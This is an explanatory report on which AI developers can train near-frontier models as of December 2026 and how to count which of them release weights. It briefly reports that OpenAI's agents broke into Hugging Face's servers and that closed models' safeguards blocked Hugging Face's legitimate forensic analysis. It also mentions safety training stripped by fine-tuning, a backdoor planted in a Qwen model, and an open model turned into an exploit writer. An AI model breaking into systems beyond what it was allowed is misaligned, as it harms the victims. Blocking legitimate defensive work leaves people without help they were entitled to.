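# Which AI developers can train frontier models, and which of them release the weights

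## Training a model and releasing its weights are separate decisions

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of them. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The finished weights hold the results of that training, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, study it, or train it further for another purpose.

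After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on machines it controls and sell access to the model, or it can post the weights online for anyone to download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Uploading the weights costs almost nothing, though giving up exclusive control of them may cost a lot. The number of developers that will put a powerful model into public hands therefore depends on which developers can train one and which of those would publish the weights.

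### Degrees of access

There are several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. Many commercial models are offered through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers and get answers back. Bengio and colleagues place the options on a scale, shown here with its last two levels merged.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
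| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also have the model trained further for a particular need | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
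| Weights, data and code | Also examine how the developer trained it, in some cases under limits on use | BigScience's BLOOM |

The first four rows are closed models, which outsiders can use, if at all, only through the developer's own products, its API or a host that the developer has licensed. A model that a customer fine-tunes over an API is still closed, because the weights stay on the provider's machines and the provider can monitor or end its use. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a closed model to a helper whose dealings with the user are controlled by a company, and an open-weight model to a helper that the user takes home.

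People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most of these developers share. Open-source software comes with its source code and a permissive licence. The counterpart for a model would include the training code and training data, which most developers that publish weights keep private. Meta, for instance, releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with the code for running them but not the code for training them. The missing material matters to a researcher who wants to repeat the training, but much less to the question of who can use a capability, because the weights are enough for that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accordingly treats publication of the weights alone as an open release. Licences vary in what they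 permit, but they do not technically prevent anyone who has the weights from using them.

### Why nobody can recall a release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could have access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could carry out the order because every use of the models depended on access that the company could cut off.

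A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open weights come with "no undo button". Hugging Face and GitHub, which host model weights, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this is a real barrier for casual users. But a takedown does not remove the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of open weights can only offer a new version and hope that people install it.

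Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Any claim that a developer does not release weights should therefore state the period it covers. The release lag, which is the time between a model's first availability and the publication of its weights, should be recorded separately. For example, Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered API access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations. Someone who checked partway through this process would have recorded the model as closed.

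Weights can also be stolen or leaked. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers. An estimate of who will obtain a capability should account for theft, but theft isn't evidence of a developer's willingness to release weights.

### Capacity and propensity

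The frontier is the capability of the best models in existence at a given date. A developer's *capacity* is its ability to train a model at or near the frontier with its own computing power, staff and money. Its *propensity to release* is the probability that, if it has such a model, it will publish the weights within a stated period.

Tarn Labs, a hypothetical company, has forty employees and a small cluster of chips for its first three years, and it publishes the weights of every model it trains. It lacks the capacity to train anything near the frontier, so its releases give the public no frontier capability.

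An investor then puts two billion dollars into Tarn. Two years later, Tarn's flagship (its most capable generally available model) matches the best in the world, and the investor wants the money back. Tarn sells the flagship through an API and has no plan to release its weights. It now has the capacity to train a frontier model but not the propensity to release one. It still releases the weights of a smaller, weaker model, so it remains on lists of open-weight developers. A forecaster who removed the developers that can't train frontier models from such a list would wrongly keep Tarn.

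Propensity is conditional on having a frontier model, so Tarn's early record is misleading because the company did not have one yet. Giving away a model that few people would pay for is weak evidence about what a company will do with one that could earn billions. An early record can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a company that kept its first models closed may later release weights to win users.

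A capable developer is an organisation that meets the stated bar for capacity and itself decides whether to release the weights. If a parent company approved or blocked every Tarn release, the parent would be the developer to count.

### Why one release is enough

Suppose several governments want to limit who has a certain capability, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws without human help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that covers international agreements to do this, lists restrictions on open source alongside coordinated export controls and security requirements. If ten developers can train a model with the capability and one of them releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use it. The other nine, by keeping their weights private, will only have delayed this until the tenth released its model.

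In one hypothetical world, ten developers can train the model and all ten only sell access. In another, three can train it and one of them publishes the weights. A stranger can download the model only in the second world, although the first has more developers capable of training it. A negotiator can use the number of capable developers to work out how many organisations an agreement on *training* would have to bind, and that number is also the maximum that could release the weights. To work out how many would have to change their plans for the weights to stay private, the negotiator needs the number of developers likely to release them.

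Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study the general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge the idea unwise, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools. Each nation means well but may misjudge the benefits, so the more nations there are, the more likely it is that at least one overrates the idea enough to act. In their numerical example, four well-meaning agents are enough for a moderately harmful project to go ahead about half the time. They add that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the act.

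AI developers only partly fit that model. They have investors, rivals and governments to think about, and they watch one another, so their judgements are neither purely altruistic nor independent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) represents a private laboratory as weighing its profit against only the share of the harm it takes into account. Even so, the most willing developer decides the outcome, whatever the developers' motives, and the average developer's attitude does little to predict it.

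Anyone can download open weights, but while some models run on a personal device, others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups will be able to run and retrain the largest models. That barrier is lower than it looks, because once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards, it can post the result for people who could never have done it themselves.

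Withholding weights is also less effective than it appears. Commey argues that it delays only those who have no other route to a comparable model, and only until one opens. The routes he lists are independent development, theft, leakage, access bought through intermediaries, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and release by a competitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which is sceptical of restrictions, argues that one jurisdiction acting alone is unlikely to contain open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries much more about what such models could do, but he similarly argues in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that safety testing before release would have to be global, and include China, to work. An agreement would fail if it left out even one developer able and willing to release a comparable model's weights.

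### The benefits and risks of open weights

Supporters of release argue that it lets a university, small firm or hospital build on a model it could never have afforded to train, adapt it to a minority language or specialised task, and keep sensitive data on its own machines. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, adds that open weights strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider. Some research on how models work internally also requires access to the weights. Open weights can help defenders against cyberattacks too. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models mistook its analysis for an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported. Even Amodei calls open-weight models without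 dangerous capabilities "a public good". However, signing the letter is poor evidence that a developer is inclined to release its own weights, since the signatories include OpenAI, whose GPT-5 is listed as closed in the table above.

Both the benefits and the risks of releasing weights come from the developer's loss of control. A provider of a closed model can refuse requests, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, without the developer knowing. Microsoft and NVIDIA, both signatories of the letter, concede in joint guidance that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally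 weakened a model's safety training. Third parties can also tamper with a file before passing it on, and researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented chip. These risks grow as models become more capable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts the benefits of openness but calls it irresponsible to release any model that could help create weapons of mass destruction.

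Whether releasing weights helps defenders more than attackers is disputed, and some of those arguing have a financial interest in the answer. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open weights. Chip makers and cloud companies, many of which signed the letter, can earn money from models that others give away. The letter's signatories expect broad access to help defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, above all in biology, where an attack might take far less time to prepare than a defence. In Commey's model, the best policy depends on the assumptions. With his baseline figures, which are assumed and not measured, sophisticated attackers shut out of a model find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43, so withholding favours the attackers.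 He warns that this alone does not make release the better policy, since release also helps opportunists who would have found no substitute. Each of his four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best for some of the values he tries. A forecaster needs to predict what each capable developer will decide, which doesn't require settling the dispute.

### The order of the work

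Estimating how many developers would release their models' weights takes five steps, and each step after the first uses the result of the one before.

1. **Choose a bar and count.** The bar might be a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, or it might be a particular skill. An agreement about one capability calls for a bar about that capability. As Commey observes, a model can be good enough to replace another at finding software flaws and still be no replacement at carrying out an intrusion.
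2. **Score the releases.** The estimator fixes in advance how to treat restrictive licences, long release lags and smaller siblings, and applies the same rule to every developer.
3. **Read the records by type of developer.** Big technology firms, startups, Chinese developers, state institutes and nonprofits work under different pressures. Many single developers have trained too few strong models for their own record to settle much.
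4. **Test the predictors.** Revenue from selling access is an obvious one, and so is distance from the frontier. Ownership and national policy may matter too, as may the sale of a complement, a product that sells better when another product, here the model, is cheap or free.
5. **Combine them.** Each capable developer gets a propensity, and together these give the expected number of releasers and the chance of at least one. The arithmetic has to allow for developers that move together. Five companies under one government can all close on the same day, and treating them as five separate chances would make a release look more certain than it is.

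## Counting the developers that can train near the frontier

To count capable developers, an estimator first chooses a bar, the minimum that a developer must have achieved to be listed. The estimator then lists every organisation whose own model has cleared the bar, adds those that have the chips, staff and money to clear it but have not done so, and removes duplicates, such as one company's model that another has adjusted and renamed. The choice of bar affects the count most. In early December 2026, a strict bar gives about four developers and a loose one gives eight to ten. Most of the developers that only the loose bar lets in publish weights.

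### Training compute as a bar

One common criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so a threshold of 10^25 is about half of that. Compute is a useful measure because it depends on chips and electricity, it doesn't change when someone writes a harder test, and outsiders can work out in advance who could afford it.

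The bar has become a poor guide to who is near the frontier, though. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, matched GPT-4's compute in 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both clear the bar and scored about 128 on the ECI in Epoch AI's October 2025 table. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and misses the bar, yet it scored 148. DeepSeek-V4-Pro misses by 3%, which is surely less than the error in the estimate. Using more compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI's Grok 4 took roughly seven times the compute of GPT-5, on figures that Epoch AI labels speculative, and scored slightly lower.

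A compute threshold is also hardest to apply to the leading companies. Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, because outsiders don't know enough about how the companies trained them.

Counts based on training compute also tend to count models rather than developers. In June 2025 Epoch found more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale. People still quote that figure as if it were the number of developers, but one company can train several such models in a year, and the figure is now well out of date. Newer lists also count models. The analyst firm RedMonk was following 96 models in September 2026, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, but those could come from 15 developers or 50.

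### Months behind the best model as a bar

The alternative is a lag bar, which counts a developer if its best model trails the best public model by no more than a set number of months. This measures results, so developers get credit for efficiency. It also fits the question of release better, because what the public gains from released weights depends on what the model can do.

A bar set by lag behind the frontier moves with the frontier, so it can't show whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by half a year at cyber tasks, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch researchers got it to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This cost about $1,000 for each of six versions. An agreement about that skill would need a fixed bar.

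Index points are easier to look up than dates, but dates are a safer measure of how far a model is behind the frontier, because the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six months should be worth about seven points. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and by 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At 14 points a year, a model that only matched GPT-5.5 Pro in November would have been about a year behind, when the actual gap was less than seven months.

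### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have mostly measured lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. That comparison covers models already available, so it doesn't directly measure what developers could train. It does show how far behind the frontier the count has to extend before it includes any developer that publishes a leading model's weights.

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to eleven points.

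Epoch calculates the lag for each day and publishes the average. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and looks back for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. To test whether a model is significantly better, Epoch resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

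This test is generous to open-weight models, which shortens the measured lag. On 28 May 2026, the top open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150, and the next leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi was therefore level with the frontier of 17 November, a little over six months earlier. If the resampling couldn't separate Kimi from any leader before Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, the lag would be less than four months. Epoch reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

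*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, with figures up to 3 December 2026. It measures a model's lag as the number of days between the first closed model reaching the same score and the release of the model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The newest open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because another 29 days had passed. A count of developers near the frontier therefore needs the lag on the date of the count rather than the lag at release.

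Comparing scores directly can give quite a different impression. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Raschka's lag is almost the same for both Kimi models. The gap in scores widened partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

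*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap is closing faster with each generation of models. It measures how long open models take to match a closed model that opens a new "era". They took 8.5 months to catch the first model that reasoned at length before answering, and 4.8 to 6 months to catch the first strong agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. This is compatible with Epoch's finding that the gap has widened slightly, because Epoch measures the gap at a typical moment rather than how long a new kind of ability stays exclusive to closed models.

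### Why the true lag is probably longer

All of these figures rely heavily on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read. A developer can train on very similar questions and raise its score without improving much elsewhere. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones, and that a US government study in May 2026 found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle thinks the Chinese developers may be teaching to the test unintentionally. Some of the difference could arise because private testers run open models through outside hosts that serve them badly, but that seems unlikely to explain a near doubling of the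 gap.

Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but that they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

Companies also hold models back. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, as Cloutier and colleagues note, and leading companies don't always release their most capable model. The lag between developers' public models therefore understates the lag between the models they can train.

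Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills are somewhat longer than Epoch's general estimate. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performed like closed models from six to seven months earlier. He used a cyber version of the ECI, which Epoch AI first built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploit writing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in earlier internal tests. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The older GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but like one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. The two institutions use different tests, so the gap may not have grown between July and October. The longer exercises are closer to a real intrusion,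 which is a reason to give more weight to the upper end of AISI's range.

### The count in December 2026

The table uses three cutoffs for how far a developer lags behind the frontier on 3 December 2026: three months, six months and one year. All the lags measure general ability on mostly public tests.

| Developer | Country | Type | Tightest bar it clears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | AI company | Three months (it has the best model) |
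| OpenAI | US | AI company | Three months |
| Google | US | Large technology firm | Three months |
| Meta | US | Large technology firm | Three months |
| Moonshot AI | China | AI company | Six months (two days short of three) |
| Amazon | US | Large technology firm | Six months (with six days to spare) |
| xAI | US | AI company | One year, possibly six months |
| Z.ai | China | AI company | One year, possibly six months |
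| DeepSeek | China | AI company | Probably one year |
| Alibaba | China | Large technology firm | Probably one year |

The evidence is weaker for the lower-ranked developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on all three indices. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November. Kimi was about three months behind, so they should be no further behind than that. Raschka gives the lags for Moonshot and Amazon directly. Amazon's new model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so without a better model Amazon would drop out of the six-month group within a week.

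Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a Western model from February, so that level is ten months old by December, and GLM-5.3 has since replaced it. In July, xAI's Grok 4.5 was among the models that reshaped Artificial Analysis's chart of intelligence against cost, at about the price of GLM-5.2, which implies that it was at least as capable. The best evidence for DeepSeek comes from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which reports that V4-Pro matched older closed systems in AISI's cyber tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max only matched GPT-5, which is now sixteen months old, so Alibaba's place in the count depends on the newer Qwen 3.8-Max being clearly better, which is probably true but is a guess.

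Four developers are within three months of the frontier, or five counting Moonshot, which misses the cutoff by two days. Six to eight are within six months, and eight to ten are within a year. The four within three months are all American. Even the one-year list covers only two countries and includes no state institute or nonprofit.

The ECI scores for 28 May 2026 are a useful check because they come from a single index. A six-month threshold on that date was Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.5. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta passed it, and Moonshot missed it by two points, well within the margin of error. A one-year threshold was the 147.3 scored by OpenAI's o3. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai passed it comfortably and xAI by a fraction of a point, while DeepSeek's older V3.2 fell just short and its V4-Pro had no score yet. At least four developers therefore passed the six-month threshold, and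 at least eight passed the one-year threshold. Amazon is the only new name since December, and this consistency is reassuring given how much individual scores change.

### Developers that could clear the bar but have not

Amazon is the best example of why the count should include developers with unused capacity. It published Ergo's weights on 1 December. A week earlier, anyone counting only developers with a model near the frontier would probably have left Amazon out.

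A poor model is weak evidence that a rich developer can't train a good one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 134 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table, more than ten points below o3, which came out in the same month. But Meta still had its chips and money, and a year after Maverick it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 and put the company back among the leaders.

Chips alone don't make a developer capable either. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds, but the largest of the Phi-3.5 models it published in 2024 took about a seventieth of GPT-4's compute to train. NVIDIA makes the chips that most of the other developers train on, and its Nemotron models are among the few large American open-weight models that RedMonk lists, along with Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines. The startup's smaller Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index in November, but it is deliberately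 small, so its score is weak evidence of what the company could do at full size.

Assigning such firms a probability makes more sense than simply including or excluding them. If, for illustration, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines each had a one-in-three chance of meeting the six-month bar during the next year, together they would add one developer to the expected count. A serious estimate would depend on whether the firm has hired a team and set aside compute for this purpose, or rents nearly all of its chips to customers.

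Most of the unused capacity is probably American. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But developers can train models in data centres they don't own, and Chinese developers have rented chips elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region had spare computing power after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules, while Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it didn't have enough. The list should include Z.ai and not the idle data centres, though there is some chance that Z.ai will lose too much capacity to stay on it.

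### Duplicates, fine-tunes and distillation

Public tables of models contain many duplicates. Claude Opus 4.6 has at least six rows in Epoch AI's May table, one for each setting tested. Some Google models appear under Google DeepMind and others under both Google and Google DeepMind, although DeepMind is a Google subsidiary. Several GLM models are listed under both Z.ai and Tsinghua University. Each pair of names should count as one developer, under the organisation that decides on release.

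Fine-tunes need more care, because the company behind one may be independent of the company that trained the original model. For example, two small American firms, Nous Research and Arcee AI, made Hermes 2 Theta by further training Meta's Llama 3. It scores well because Meta had already done the expensive part of the training. Neither firm should count as a near-frontier developer because of this model. Leaving them out doesn't bias an estimate of releases, because they could only start from weights that Meta had already published. A firm that later trains its own model from scratch is added to the list like any other developer.

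The most contentious entries are the Chinese developers that American companies and officials accuse of distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions, @IT reports. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. An estimator can count them today without settling this, because Kimi's weights contain the abilities even if Moonshot learned partly from Claude's answers.

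Distillation matters much more for a count of next year's developers. A developer that depends on copying other developers' models is unlikely to take the lead, and it will fall back if the others find ways to stop it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that these and the chip shortage could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months. Moonshot would then fail the six-month bar but pass the one-year bar, and the six-month list could be entirely American. A single export rule or defence against copying could set back all four Chinese developers at once, and a forecast for late 2027 should allow for that.

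## Deciding what counts as a release

After listing the capable developers, an estimator has to mark which of them release weights, and the result depends heavily on the rule for what counts as a release. OpenAI published the weights of a small model in April 2026 but has kept every flagship since 2020 closed, so it counts as a releaser under some rules but not others.

The best rule for estimating who would release a frontier model is to count a developer as a releaser if, in the past twelve months, it has published a model's weights for anyone to download, under any licence, no more than six months after first offering the model. On the day the weights come out, the model must meet the same threshold that the estimator used to count capable developers.

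### OpenAI's release record

OpenAI began by publishing weights, releasing GPT-1's in 2018, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It released GPT-2 in stages: a much smaller version in February, one with 345 million parameters (individual weights) in May, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and larger language models had come out.

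GPT-3, in 2020, was the first flagship model that OpenAI sold access to without ever releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead: sales would pay for its research, small businesses could use a model too big for them to run, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. The second reason is weaker now that cloud companies host open-weight models for their customers. OpenAI (2024) left it out when explaining the decision to the US government, but repeated the arguments about money and misuse. As an example of stopping misuse, it said that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware.

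OpenAI has also had a competitive motive for releasing weights. In October 2022 Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out in Musk v. Altman. OpenAI did not release such a model for almost three years.

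On 31 March 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months, Singh reported for Reuters. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company planned the release because customers wanted to fine-tune models and run them on their own premises (quoted in Willison, 2025). In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, but on 5 August it published gpt-oss in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests.

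Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might. It found that even these versions fell short of the "high" capability level in its safety policy, and it says this informed its decision to publish. This test gets harder to pass as models improve. If a model reaches the "high" level, OpenAI can still sell access to it with safeguards, but it can't count on those safeguards once the weights are public.

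OpenAI has published weights at least twice since then, though neither of these two models is general-purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a version of gpt-oss, released in October 2025, that checks messages against a safety policy. Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, has 1.5 billion parameters and finds personal information in a text so that the user can mask it. According to OpenAI, it labels text but doesn't write any. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper models, but no open weights. Its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

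### Which models to look at

Counting any developer that has published a model is the easiest rule to apply, and it identifies companies willing to release some weights. But it would put OpenAI and Google on the same footing as a developer that publishes its best models. Like the hypothetical Tarn Labs, a company may publish only models that don't compete with what it sells. OpenAI's Privacy Filter couldn't replace GPT-6.2 Astra for anyone, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer are smaller and weaker than other models from the same companies.

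Counting only flagships avoids this, because a developer has the most to lose by releasing its flagship, but it is too strict for a developer that is far ahead. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, five points below Astra. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 47. If OpenAI published Sol's weights, the public could download a much better model than any available now, yet a flagship rule would still mark OpenAI as closed. It is better to ask whether the published model clears the bar. The flagship is still the first model to check, because if it misses the bar, the developer's weaker models almost certainly do too.

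The estimator also has to decide how far back to look. Release policies change, so a developer's older releases may not reflect its current policy, but leaving them out removes evidence that is already scarce when the developer has trained only a few strong models. RedMonk lists OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba as developers that have changed their terms from one version to the next, and not always to more restrictive ones. If the whole history counted, OpenAI would qualify as having released the weights of a flagship model because of GPT-2, which it made before it had a product to sell.

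Looking only at a developer's newest flagship is too narrow, because it rests on a single decision that may not be final. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had been out for sixteen days on 3 December 2026. Twelve months is a compromise that usually includes several models from each leading developer. The exact length can matter, since an eighteen-month period would include gpt-oss, which was sixteen months old on that date.

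### Promises and delays

A promise to publish weights is some evidence that a developer will do so, because breaking the promise would annoy the people the developer wanted to impress. OpenAI released gpt-oss 127 days after Altman announced the plan. But the release was on hold for part of that time, with no new date, and nothing came of Altman's 2022 proposal for years. When RedMonk wrote its survey in September 2026, Meta had promised weights for its Muse models but had not published them. An estimator can raise their estimate of a developer's propensity to release weights because of a promise, but should record a release only when people can download the weights.

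Even developers that reliably publish weights often take a while. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights within 10 to 14 days, while American ones frequently take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about half a point in 12 days and nearly four points in 100, so the Chinese delay makes almost no difference to the public. A rule that accepted only same-day releases would still exclude many Chinese models.

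RedMonk thinks that the delays are getting longer and that most are now for commercial reasons, whereas the early ones were mainly for safety reviews. Exceptions include Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights until after its safety evaluations. The American figure may include time when nobody outside the company could use the model, because RedMonk counts from when a developer announces a model or makes it available. GPT-2's full release came 264 days after its announcement, but its lag measured from first availability was close to zero, because only OpenAI's partners had the full version before November.

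The release lag avoids this problem because it starts at first availability. A six-month limit leaves room for the slower American releases, but it also means that a recent model can be pending. GPT-6.2 Astra has until 17 May 2027, so it is too early to record a final refusal, though few people expect OpenAI to release the weights. The six months have already passed for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026.

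### Which licence terms matter

Published weights come with a licence, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates permissive licences from custom ones. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone may use, modify, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek uses MIT, and OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. The Linux Foundation wrote another permissive licence, OpenMDW, to cover weights, data and code together.

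Custom licences add conditions. Some require companies with revenue above a set amount to make a separate agreement with the developer. For M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, the threshold is $20 million a year. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen 3.8-Max also have commercial restrictions. Other licences require branding, such as the words "Built with Llama", or forbid certain uses.

These conditions matter to a startup choosing a model to build on, but much less for estimating who would release a frontier model. A commercial restriction limits who may lawfully profit from the weights, but it doesn't stop anyone from obtaining them, and a criminal group would ignore it. Even for law-abiding users, enforcement is limited. Lambert notes that many of the terms are untested in court and that the branding requirements have mostly not taken hold, and RedMonk notes that the law hasn't settled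 whether copyright covers weights.

Revenue gates have some effect on access to the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users depend on a company that hosts it. If fewer companies can host it on acceptable terms, it will cost more and be harder to find. That effect is worth recording next to the release, but it isn't a reason to score the release as closed, because the organisations most able to misuse such a model can run it themselves.

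Terms do matter when they determine who can get the weights. A developer hasn't published the weights if people have to apply for them and can be turned down, or if it shares them only with partners, as OpenAI did in May 2019 with the two largest versions of GPT-2.

### Why a share of models says little about developers

RedMonk reports that 51% of the 96 models it tracks, or about 49, are open "in some fashion". The share of developers that release their models may differ, because a developer counts once for every model on the list.

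Between July and November 2026, OpenAI released at least eight closed language models: GPT-5.6, three versions of GPT-6, two of GPT-6.1 and two of GPT-6.2. A tally of models would count this one company's policy eight times. A developer that released the weights of one model in eight sizes would distort the tally just as much in the other direction.

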